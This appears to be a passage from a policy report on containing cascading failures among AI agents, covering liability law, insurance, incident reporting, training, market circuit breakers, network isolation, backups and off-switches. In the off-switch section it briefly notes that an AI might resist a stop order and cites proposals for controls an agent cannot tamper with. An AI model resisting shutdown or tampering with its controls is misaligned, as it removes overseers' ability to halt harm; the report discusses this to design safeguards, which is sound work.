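The directive's largest gap is the losses it leaves out. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. In the cooling example, the injured patient could claim, but the data centre could not claim for its ruined servers, nor the hospital for lost income. Most of the cost of a long cloud outage would probably fall outside the directive too, although national law may allow other claims.

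A manufacturer is liable for another company's component only if it authorised or consented to the connection. Making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. A developer whose agent can hire any other agent from a public directory might therefore escape liability for a defect in the agent it hired. The developer's own agent could still be defective, for example if it handed over dangerous tasks without checks.

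Another defence may matter more for agents than for most products. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Since methods for testing many agents together are still immature, a company might use this defence for harm that appears only when agents interact. However, the directive's introductory text states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. Countries may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

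Victims' rights will differ between countries at first. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law, and 13 countries had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. In every country, agents already on the market stay under the old rules unless a substantial update turns them into new products.

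Under Germany's law, courts can order evidence from third parties as well as from the defendant, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. This goes beyond the directive and suits cases involving chains of agents. A patient who sues the broker's software supplier, for example, could seek the contractor's logs. But third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal does not lead courts to presume that the defendant's product was defective.

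The proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed fault-based claims, which can include a company's financial losses where national law allows them. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to what its AI did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. According to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), liability for AI therefore remains a matter for national laws, some of which implement EU directives.

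The withdrawal is still in dispute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and lets authorities fine them, which does not compensate the people harmed.

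The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. A manufacturer can escape liability under the Product Liability Directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which might protect a developer whose unreleased model does damage during a test. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because it is a company. Risto Uuk, lead author of the survey of 76 AI experts, tells Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, wants a new act to cover testing and development.

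The American bill covers damage during testing or ordinary use, but only from hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes such damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Existing federal hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when a company did not know what its agent was doing.

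Senator Josh Hawley, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). As described, the bill would not apply if either happened through an ordinary error rather than hacking. A separate bill might apply, because it would class AI systems as products for liability claims (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A House Democrat also circulated a draft on 7 October to make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

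### What insurance can and cannot cover

Insurers can readily price losses that strike different clients at different times. Suppose 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If their failures are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million in an average year, and its payments will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 depend on one AI model that fails for everyone at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. If that happened, an insurer with $20 million would go bankrupt and leave 98% of the losses unpaid.

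An insurer can reduce this danger by asking clients which models and cloud providers they use, and by limiting how many clients it covers that depend on the same one. It can also charge clients less if they test their backups or roll out updates in stages. These measures would encourage diversity without a regulator having to require it, provided that clients know their own suppliers and the insurer can check their answers.

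Existing insurance policies may not cover an agent's behaviour at all. National Law Review reports that insurers say traditional liability policies weren't written with autonomous AI in mind, and that it is unclear how their exclusions for "expected or intended" injury apply. The article, which takes the policyholders' side, predicts that the usual rules of interpretation will favour them. It also warns that a single incident may be a cyberattack, a product failure and a professional error at once, so a company with separate policies for each could find that none clearly covers the loss.

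Compulsory insurance could help when a firm has too little money for liability to matter. In the three-firm example, the firm with only $20 million had no reason to spend $4 million on the precaution. If it had to insure against the whole loss, an insurer would charge it at least $9 million unless it took the precaution.

Experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026 discussed a proposal based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators must contribute if an accident costs more than one policy covers. This coverage includes suppliers, so compensation depends less on which company made the mistake. The law also limits the industry's total liability.

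For AI, such a pool would make large sums available and give companies a reason to monitor one another's safety. If 40 developers each promised up to $100 million after an accident, victims could draw on $4 billion. But Keith reports that experts at the panel said rapid change makes AI risks hard to price and different companies' systems may share weaknesses. A fault in a widely used component could leave many of the 40 facing their own losses just when they had to pay into the pool. A limit on total liability would also weaken the incentive to prevent the largest failures. Finally, regulators know where every reactor is and who runs it, but nobody yet has that information for AI agents.

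### The case for liability and its limits

The best argument for liability is that it rewards precautions no regulator has thought of. No official would have thought of limiting Amazon's automatic health checks, which Amazon itself decided to do only after its 2025 outage. A company that expected to pay for its customers' losses would have had more reason to look for such weaknesses before an outage. Liability also applies to new kinds of systems before a standard exists for them.

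The size of the effect is uncertain. The California Senate analysis asserts that negligence law prompts companies to invest in testing and monitoring, but gives no figures. Hawley presented his view as a prediction. The general AI panel's support for national liability laws is also opinion, not a measurement of results.

Liability has little effect when victims don't sue. If a cloud outage costs nine million people $10 each, the total is $90 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $10. Victims can combine small claims in a collective lawsuit where the law allows it. A regulator can also fine the company even if nobody sues, although the money may not reach the victims.

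Courts are also slow and costly. The California analysis estimates the staff cost of one court day at about $10,500, excluding lawyers' and experts' fees. Under the EU directive, a victim has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of six months, so the evidence could be gone long before that deadline.

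Large failures can also cause harm that private claims do not capture well, such as damage to national security. Keith reports that panellists doubted whether existing liability law deals adequately with risks to critical infrastructure.

### Protecting people and companies that report

Liability can give a company a reason to hide the harm its systems cause. Suppose a firm finds that its agent caused $2 million of damage, and that the victims have only a 20% chance of tracing it. Silence costs the firm $400,000 on average, while a report that leads to full compensation costs $2 million. Doubling the damages would double the savings from silence. If the authorities discovered the concealment only when the victims traced the damage, a fine for concealment would have to exceed $8 million to make reporting cheaper.

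At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley called for AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, and Chris Painter, the president of METR, urged companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

The bill that Hawley announced the next day could worsen the conflict. A developer's liability would depend partly on whether it knew that its agent could hack. An engineer's internal report of a near miss would help prove that it knew, so a manager who could face prison might prefer that nobody wrote one. The words "had reason to know" reduce the benefit of deliberate ignorance, but a prosecutor would still have an easier case with a written warning than without one.

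Germany's new law may create a similar problem. It lets courts order market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence, and such authorities will also receive reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. A company might therefore write its reports with a future lawsuit in mind. Protections for trade secrets and limits on excessive requests will reduce that risk, but they were not designed to encourage candour.

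Exempting a company from compensation because it reported a failure would go too far. Victims would be left with their losses, and a reckless firm could escape liability just by reporting. A government could instead waive fines for companies that report promptly and completely, alongside the aviation-style rule that protects a report but not the logs behind it. All companies responsible for the harm would still owe compensation, but those that failed to report properly would also face fines. Employees who report a failure need separate protection from dismissal and lawsuits.

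The EU directive already protects companies that correct a defect. Courts must take a recall into account, but it does not by itself create a presumption that the product was defective. Releasing a better version does not prove that the old one was unsafe. Without such rules, a company might delay an urgent update for fear of seeming to admit fault.

Openness can also help a defendant. In California, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime and unfair competition laws. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has defended itself by citing its published technical report and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. If courts give weight to such conduct, lawyers will have a reason to advise companies to report.

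## What can public education and training contribute?

Education and training change what people can do when a system fails. Training matters most for the staff who run autonomous systems and the officials who handle emergencies, because they can shorten a slow cascade. Educating the general public can reduce the harm from losing a service but will rarely stop the failure from spreading. The evidence is limited, and most of it comes from driving, hospitals and natural disasters rather than networks of AI agents.

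| Audience | Before a cascade | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Keep supplies and a second way to pay or communicate | Manage without the service and keep emergency lines free | Report harm that companies may have missed |
| Staff who operate or supervise systems | Learn what the system depends on and practise working without it | Notice the fault, warn others and take over | Restart in a safe order and report near misses |
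| Emergency officials | Rehearse with the companies that run vital services | Decide who gets scarce help first and keep public messages consistent | Find out where the response went wrong and change the plans |

### The case for education

People who can manage without a service for a while lose less when it fails, and they may also keep the failure from spreading. Suppose a power cut hits 100,000 homes, and 5% of them call the emergency number within an hour to ask what has happened. If the call centre can answer 3,000 calls an hour, 2,000 callers get no answer, including some with real emergencies. If the public knows to turn on a radio instead and only 2% call, the centre can answer everyone.

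Trained staff can notice a fault and take over from the automation. Engineers might have finished the recovery from the 2025 Amazon outage sooner if they had rehearsed it.

Education could also help a government keep expensive rules in place. People can easily resent a backup requirement that adds €10 a year to every electricity bill, because they don't see the blackouts it prevents. Some indirect evidence suggests that campaigns affect such attitudes. Brommesson and Bengtsson (2019), in *Staten som kommunikatör*, surveyed the same Swedes just before a national campaign on preparing for crisis or war and two weeks after it. Afterwards, respondents were more afraid of severe power cuts and assigned more responsibility for preparedness to various parties, including citizens. Their trust in the authorities did not change. People who fear power cuts may be more willing to pay for backups, but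 they may also only prepare their own homes.

The AI ethics panel ranked education campaigns third out of 52 measures. The British infrastructure experts worried most about a poor response to incidents, caused partly by a lack of training.

### The case against ranking it high

Many cascades happen too fast for people to intervene. No course would have enabled a trader to analyse and halt the 2010 stock market crash in time. Training is more likely to help with slower failures, such as the Amazon outage.

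The public also has no say in how systems are connected. A patient can't choose which cloud provider the hospital uses, and usually can't find out. A government that relies on public education therefore puts some of the burden on the people with the least control over the cause. In Sweden, at least, people came to expect more of both institutions and individuals, so the campaign did not simply shift responsibility to individuals.

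Advice that is sensible for one household can do damage when everyone follows it at once. If a bank's payment system fails and officials tell people to withdraw cash, the cash machines may run out within hours. Advising people months earlier to keep a little cash at home avoids that rush.

### Can operators take over in time?

Researchers have studied the handover from automation to people most closely in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who must take control when the automation reaches its limits. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to begin deliberately steering or braking after a takeover request. Mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

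The average response time is a poor basis for a safety rule because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest to take back control. Response times also vary with traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Earlier requests to take control help only up to a point, since drivers may mistake a very early one for a false alarm.

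Another set, of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, has a shorter average of about 1.14 seconds. Many of those drivers were probably professional testers, so training could explain part of the difference. But Liang and colleagues point out that results from real cars and simulators can differ substantially regardless of training.

Taking control also doesn't make a situation safe at once. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed) was shorter in the five seconds after the handover than in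 the five seconds before. A closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, so this doesn't mean the drivers made things worse. But a safety plan has to allow time after the handover as well as before it.

Wang and Zhou also found that drivers began to act before the automation disengaged in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. This is weak evidence that attentive drivers notice danger before the automation does, because in many cars pressing the brake turns the automation off.

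Unlike a driver, who supervises one car, fleet staff supervise many machines. Suppose one employee looks after 20 delivery robots and needs three minutes to help each one. If all 20 stop at the same time, the last robot waits 57 minutes for help to begin.

| Staffing | Time per robot | Wait for the last robot |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | 3 minutes | 57 minutes |
| One employee with better training | 2 minutes | 38 minutes |
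| Two employees without the extra training | 3 minutes | 27 minutes |

Training cuts the wait by a third here, but adding a second employee cuts it by more than half. So better training alone might not have been enough for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

### Do emergency exercises work?

Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through their response to an imagined emergency, while those in a live exercise carry out their tasks in close to real time. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) had a rare chance to study both in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, because health services in Manchester held one of each about two months before a bomb killed 22 people at the city's arena in May 2017.

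The researchers surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them to the Manchester bombing. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own training higher than the other 50 did (3.61 against 3.06 on average). The two groups rated their own performance and their organisation's coordination similarly. Of the 28 who had attended the live exercise, 24 said it had improved their response, compared with 5 of 13 for the tabletop exercise. Some people had attended both.

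This is weaker evidence that exercises improved the response than Skryabina and colleagues suggest. They call it strong and objective, but all the ratings came from the responders themselves, and those who found the exercises useful may have been more willing to answer. However, the comparison may hide some of the benefit, because attendees reported that colleagues who had missed the exercises also gained from working with those who had attended.

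The interviews are more persuasive because they describe specific changes. The exercises had tested a plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers didn't have to phone round on the night. Staff had also corrected basic problems with the supply of blood. Officials could prepare for a cloud outage in much the same way, by agreeing beforehand which hospitals would get scarce backup capacity and then testing the agreement.

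The benefit of an exercise may fade. One interviewee panicked for the first few minutes, until they found a card listing their tasks, and could not say whether the response would have gone as well six months after the exercise. English hospitals only have to hold a major live exercise once every three years. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, about half of those who took part will have gone by the next one.

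Other research on exercises rarely tracks how participants perform in a real emergency. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies of tabletop exercises for ambulance crews and others who respond before patients reach hospital. Ten studies measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only two measured later behaviour and three measured results for patients or the wider system. Only one was a randomised trial. Participants may therefore like a tabletop exercise and learn from it without anyone knowing whether it improves their response to an emergency.

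### What London's emergency planners think

Emergency planners in London took cascades seriously in 2017, but did not think their policies or training had caught up. In *Perceptions of cascading risk and interconnected failures in emergency planning*, Pescaroli analysed 54 questionnaires from a workshop at City Hall that March. Participants came from organisations including emergency services, local authorities, utilities, businesses and universities. They worked through a scenario that began with a heatwave in ANYTOWN, a model of an imaginary city that London officials developed to teach how one disruption leads to others.

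| Question | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| How relevant are cascading events to emergency management? | 4.70 |
| Can the loss of essential services endanger people? | 4.57 |
| Does UK emergency planning cater for service disruptions? | 3.31 |
| Have you had enough training on cascading events? | 2.90 |
| Do existing policies give cascades priority? | 2.88 |
| Does practice give them priority? | 2.81 |
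| Do agreements on cross-border crises cover them? | 2.57 |

More than half of the respondents (56.6%) had already attended training on cascades or interdependence, and nearly three-quarters knew of methods for mapping the wider effects of a disruption, so telling them that cascades are dangerous would add little. They wanted free guidelines (3.92) and tabletop exercises (3.87) more than webinars (3.36). Nearly all the emergency services and local authorities valued tabletop exercises, but utilities were undecided and other businesses tended to find them less useful. This is a problem for governments because utilities and businesses run many of the systems that fail.

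When Pescaroli asked who should keep public information consistent during a disruption, 82% of respondents named the government and 52% the utilities, with many choosing several bodies. Officials could use an exercise to settle who is responsible. Otherwise, companies affected by the same cascade may give customers different explanations.

The sample was small and came from people who chose to attend a workshop on the subject, so other planners may be less aware of cascades. The workshop also dealt with physical infrastructure and predates today's AI agents, so its participants' concern about cascades does not show that they would recognise one caused by software.

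### Do household campaigns change what people do?

The best available summary finds little firm evidence that teaching households to prepare for disasters works. *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness* (Amberson, Heagele and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of methods such as classes, home visits and help from neighbours, and found no clear effect on households' supplies or knowledge. The estimate for supplies was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit, no effect or serious harm.

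Amberson and colleagues found that preparedness behaviour improved by about half a standard deviation among people who received help. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received help did better than about 70% of those who did not. They have very low certainty in this result, and it does not apply to leaflets or television campaigns, which they counted as the comparison.

Giving people supplies may be more reliable than telling them to buy some. In *Nurses Taking on Readiness Measures (N-TORM)*, nurses in an American city met 31 elderly or medically frail people one at a time, worked through a booklet with them and gave each a free emergency kit. Average preparedness scores rose from 5.5 to 20.2. The study had no comparison group, and the kit probably accounts for some of the rise. Still, a government with a limited budget could start with people who depend on medical equipment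 at home, because a long power cut is most dangerous for them.

### The AI literacy duty and official advice

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems, and organisations that use them, to address their staff's understanding of AI. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that the original text required measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026, organisations need only take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

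According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission wanted to remove the duty on companies, but the European Parliament kept it in this softer form. In the Omnibus, the European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms and the difficulty of setting one strict rule for every kind of organisation. Governments and the Commission must now support training efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

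National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The article sets no required level of knowledge, so the authorities may find it hard to prove a breach. Liability could strengthen the duty. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, warns in *AI literacy* that a lack of AI literacy may count as a failure of care if harm results, and advises organisations to record their training.

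The training duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers staff and contractors, not the public, and the article does not mention cascading failure. Organisations must consider the context in which they use AI, so a grid company could reasonably cover cascades in its training. But the course content suggested by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which runs from basic concepts to training for specific roles, doesn't mention them either.

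Germany offers free training to help organisations comply, including online courses and about 100 instructors who advise smaller firms. The EU's AI Office has collected more than 40 examples of AI literacy work from companies and public bodies, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Elsewhere, progress on AI literacy is uneven, according to the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries.

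Civil defence agencies advise people on coping with outages. Sweden recommends that people prepare to manage on their own for a week, while authorities in the United States and Canada have used 72 hours, according to the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Basics of home preparedness*. In 2024, Sweden sent a crisis brochure to 5.2 million households. A business version followed in January 2026 for 130,000 workplaces that employ about 85% of the country's workers, according to the agency's *New brochure to strengthen the role of businesses in total defence*.

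The agency's introduction to the household brochure mentions war, extreme weather, terrorism, cyberattacks and disinformation, but not accidental failures of automated systems. Much of the advice still applies to such failures. Stored water, for example, is just as useful when a software fault stops the pumps. The advice helps less when people lose a digital service. A week's food would not have helped people who relied on Signal during the Amazon outage, but a second way to reach family and colleagues would have, if it did not also run on Amazon's servers.

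## When do shutdown powers, isolation and backups stop a cascade?

Stopping a faulty system contains a cascade if the stop comes before the failure has spread and something else can take over the system's work. Four measures make this more likely: off-switches, automatic limits that pause activity, networks that operators can divide, and backups that don't share the weakness of the system they replace. Such stops are best documented in financial markets, but even there researchers disagree about how much they help.

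### Stopping part of a network

Suppose a hospital group runs five connected systems: an ordering agent, a pharmacy system, a blood bank system, an ambulance dispatcher and a data hub that carries messages between the other four. A fault makes the ordering agent send false stock figures, which corrupt the pharmacy's records within ten minutes. The pharmacy passes the errors to the blood bank by minute 20, and the blood bank passes them to the dispatcher by minute 30. Staff notice the problem at minute 15.

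| Response at minute 15 | Off or faulty after an hour | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agent, pharmacy, blood bank, dispatcher | Hub |
| Switch off the hub | All five | None |
| Disconnect only the agent | Agent, pharmacy, blood bank, dispatcher | Hub |
| Disconnect the agent and the pharmacy | Agent, pharmacy | Hub, blood bank, dispatcher |

Switching off the hub stops every system, because the others can't work without it. That may still be better than doing nothing, since a dispatcher that is off could be less dangerous than one that sends ambulances to the wrong hospital. The partial stop works best, but only if staff know the errors have reached the pharmacy. If they can't tell how far the errors have spread, they may have to stop everything.

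In 2021, ransomware hit the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems. The pipeline itself could still run, according to *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by PCAST, the US president's science advisers. The operators nevertheless shut down 5,500 miles of it for four days, which disrupted fuel supplies across the East Coast. PCAST blames fear and a poor understanding of how the digital and physical parts fitted together.

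### What an off-switch has to do

Shutting down an agent takes several steps. A person or a monitoring program first has to notice the fault and send a stop command. Software outside the agent then ends its processes and cancels its credentials, so that tasks it has already started cannot continue in its name. Finally, staff have to reverse whatever it left half done. If an agent has sent out 500 wrong purchase orders, for example, stopping it prevents further orders but does not cancel those already sent.

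Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe similar requirements in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They say people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs should undo its effects when necessary. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that staff can reverse each group as a unit. This would work for a database entry but not for a drug a patient has already taken.

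The companion report also describes responses short of a full stop. IBM's "containment ladder" starts by slowing an agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch. The lower steps suit cascades well because they leave most of the service running. The general AI panel gave off-switches 70% top scores, but it voted only on turning the AI off, so the scores don't show whether experts would prefer the lower steps.

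A system may not stop when ordered because of a fault, a lost connection or resistance by an AI, so operators also need an independent way to cut its power and network access.

### Automatic limits in finance

Trading programs act too fast for people to supervise each decision, so US markets rely on limits that take effect automatically.

| Limit | What it checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade risk control | The size and price of each order, and the firm's total exposure | Blocks the order |
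| Single-stock price band | A share's price against its average over the previous five minutes | Prevents trades outside the band, and may pause trading in that share for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | Stops trading for 15 minutes at 7% and again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |

Pre-trade controls act closest to the source of a failure. US rules require brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. If a firm's limit is $5 million and a faulty program keeps sending orders for $50,000, the check lets the first 100 through and blocks the rest. But each check covers only one firm's orders, so it can miss a danger that arises from many firms' valid orders combined.

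Each price band applies to one company's shares, whichever firm is trading them. When regulators introduced the bands after the 2010 crash, they set them at 5% for the largest shares and 10% for others, and doubled them around the start and end of the day, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. Market-wide halts stop all trading. According to the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), this includes shares traded away from the exchanges, which keeps sellers from moving there.

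Regulators have struggled to choose the thresholds for market-wide trading halts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and trading firms, recounts that the first halt came in October 1997, after the market fell only 4.5%. Prices fell again when trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges decided that the thresholds were too low and raised the first one to 10%. In the 2010 crash the market fell about 9%, which was too little to trigger a halt, and the exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7%.

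The 7% threshold took effect in 2013, and the market first reached it in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and similar securities on time, but coordination with other markets was less smooth. The Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures stopped them by hand after its staff heard the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 late trades. A one-minute delay did little harm in March 2020, but it would matter more in a crash as fast as the one in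 2010.

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings subsided after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without a halt. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission made the rules permanent, it called the evidence of a calming effect "not conclusive" in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), although it agreed that the halts did not appear to have harmed the market.

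The March 2020 halts are also limited evidence about cascades. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March came a second after it, before most of the index's shares had started trading. Prices were reacting to news about the pandemic and the economy, and there is little sign that a fault was spreading from one trading program to another. The halts showed that trading in thousands of securities can stop and restart in an orderly way, but not that a halt can interrupt a chain of automated reactions.

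### Does a coming halt speed up selling?

An investor who expects a trading halt has a reason to sell before it, because nobody can sell during it. If many investors do this, their selling pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market that has a trading halt with one that does not. In the model, prices become much more volatile as the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt. The team then looked for the same pattern in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. They measured how far the market was from the next halt, which let them study many days when no halt occurred (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Volatility and trading both rose as the market got closer to a halt.

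Other evidence suggests there was no magnet effect. The WFE, the trade body for the world's exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect, because prices kept falling past the 7% threshold after the halts but never reached the 13% threshold. This argument is weak, because selling could speed up before a threshold and still continue after it. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that the March 2020 price falls appeared to accelerate towards the threshold. But prices tend to swing more in any steep fall, so acceleration alone doesn't show that the approaching halt caused it.

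China's experience suggests that a tight threshold can backfire. In January 2016 it introduced a halt at 5%, triggered it on two of the first four days, and quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Market-wide halts can also interact with price limits on individual stocks. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, in a small group of stocks with their own upper price limits, the pull of those limits on prices grew up to sixfold as the market neared a general halt.

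Hui Chen, an economist who worked on the American study, recommends setting thresholds well outside a market's normal swings and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a theoretical model to argue for triggering halts based on volatility, which it suggests would weaken the magnet effect.

AI agents could also create a magnet effect. If agents that buy electricity expect a regulator to pause the market, they may all rush to buy before the pause. Limiting how fast each agent can act would avoid this because it gives them no common deadline. Nobody appears to have tested this on real networks of agents.

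### Dividing a network

Electricity grids instead disconnect some users to keep the rest supplied. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency drops. If it drops too far, other power stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse. Automatic switches cut off blocks of customers before that happens. If a grid with 1,000 megawatts of demand loses 100 megawatts of supply, cutting off a tenth of the demand restores the balance and leaves the rest with power.

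Power cuts may seriously harm the people who lose electricity. Grid operators ordered large cuts during the Texas freeze of February 2021, and PCAST reports that more than 4.5 million homes lost power. It also cites a study that found the grid had come close to a cascade that would have shut it down for weeks or months. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which reduced the electricity supply further. Operators need to know in advance which customers the network itself depends on.

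Computer networks can be divided too. In discussions for *Keeping America Safe* (Brenner, 2017), security professionals from the electricity, finance, communications, and oil and gas industries overwhelmingly believed that some parts of their systems could not be made reasonably secure unless they were isolated from public networks. They disagreed about how much isolation was right. A water plant with no internet connection can't receive a harmful command through it, but its engineers also lose remote monitoring and quick security updates. A compromise is a connection that staff can cut in an emergency, provided that the plant can run without it. The only reliable way to find out whether it can is to cut the connection during a test.

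For AI agents, division means limiting how many other systems each agent can reach. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- Developers can cap how much damage a single fault could do before they put the agents to work.
- They can limit how many agents run at once and how many times one agent can pass a task to another.
- Cloud providers can run each agent on its own operating system kernel, so that a failure in one doesn't bring down others on the same machine.

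Limiting the rounds of delegation between agents can greatly reduce the number of agents a faulty instruction reaches. If each agent can start three others, two rounds produce at most 13 agents, including the first, while five rounds produce up to 364.

But these limits mostly apply within one company's system. Bengio and colleagues conclude that detecting and containing failures that build up across several companies' agents will require measures "that no single party can implement alone". For example, a broker can limit its own agents to two handovers, but a contractor that receives the task may restart the count. The companies would have to pass the count along with the task and agree to respect it. Bengio and colleagues also caution that multi-agent research is less mature than many other parts of agent safety, so a government that wrote detailed limits into law now might soon have to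 change them.

### Backups that fail differently

A backup can be a second copy of the same system (redundancy) or a system with a different design (diversity). A second copy protects against a broken machine or a local power cut, but not against a flaw that both copies share, so a less reliable system with a different design is sometimes the better backup.

Suppose a main system fails 1% of the time.

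| Backup | How often the backup fails | How often both fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| Identical copy, with no shared flaws | 1% | 0.01% |
| Identical copy, with a tenth of failures due to a shared flaw | 1% | About 0.11% |
| Different design, with no shared flaws | 5% | 0.05% |

The backup with a different design fails five times as often as the copy that shares the main system's flaw, but users lose all service about half as often. PCAST recommends a wider choice of suppliers to avoid shared flaws. The advantage disappears if both designs depend on the same cloud provider.

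The system that triggers market-wide trading halts receives the S&P 500 index through three data feeds, so it has a backup if one fails. But all three carry the same calculation, so an error in it would reach them all. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group therefore recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index independently.

A backup can also fail because of its connection to the main system. In January 2023, the US system that sends safety alerts to pilots went down, delaying about 9,000 flights. The Federal Aviation Administration found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the main database with its backup. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argues that pilots should have had another way to receive the alerts, so they could still take off.

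### Who could order a stop?

The right person to order a stop depends mainly on how fast the failure spreads. A government could divide the authority roughly as follows.

| Time available | Who stops it | Evidence needed | What stops | How essential services continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | An automatic limit that officials approved beforehand | A measured threshold | A market or one type of transaction | The limit exempts them |
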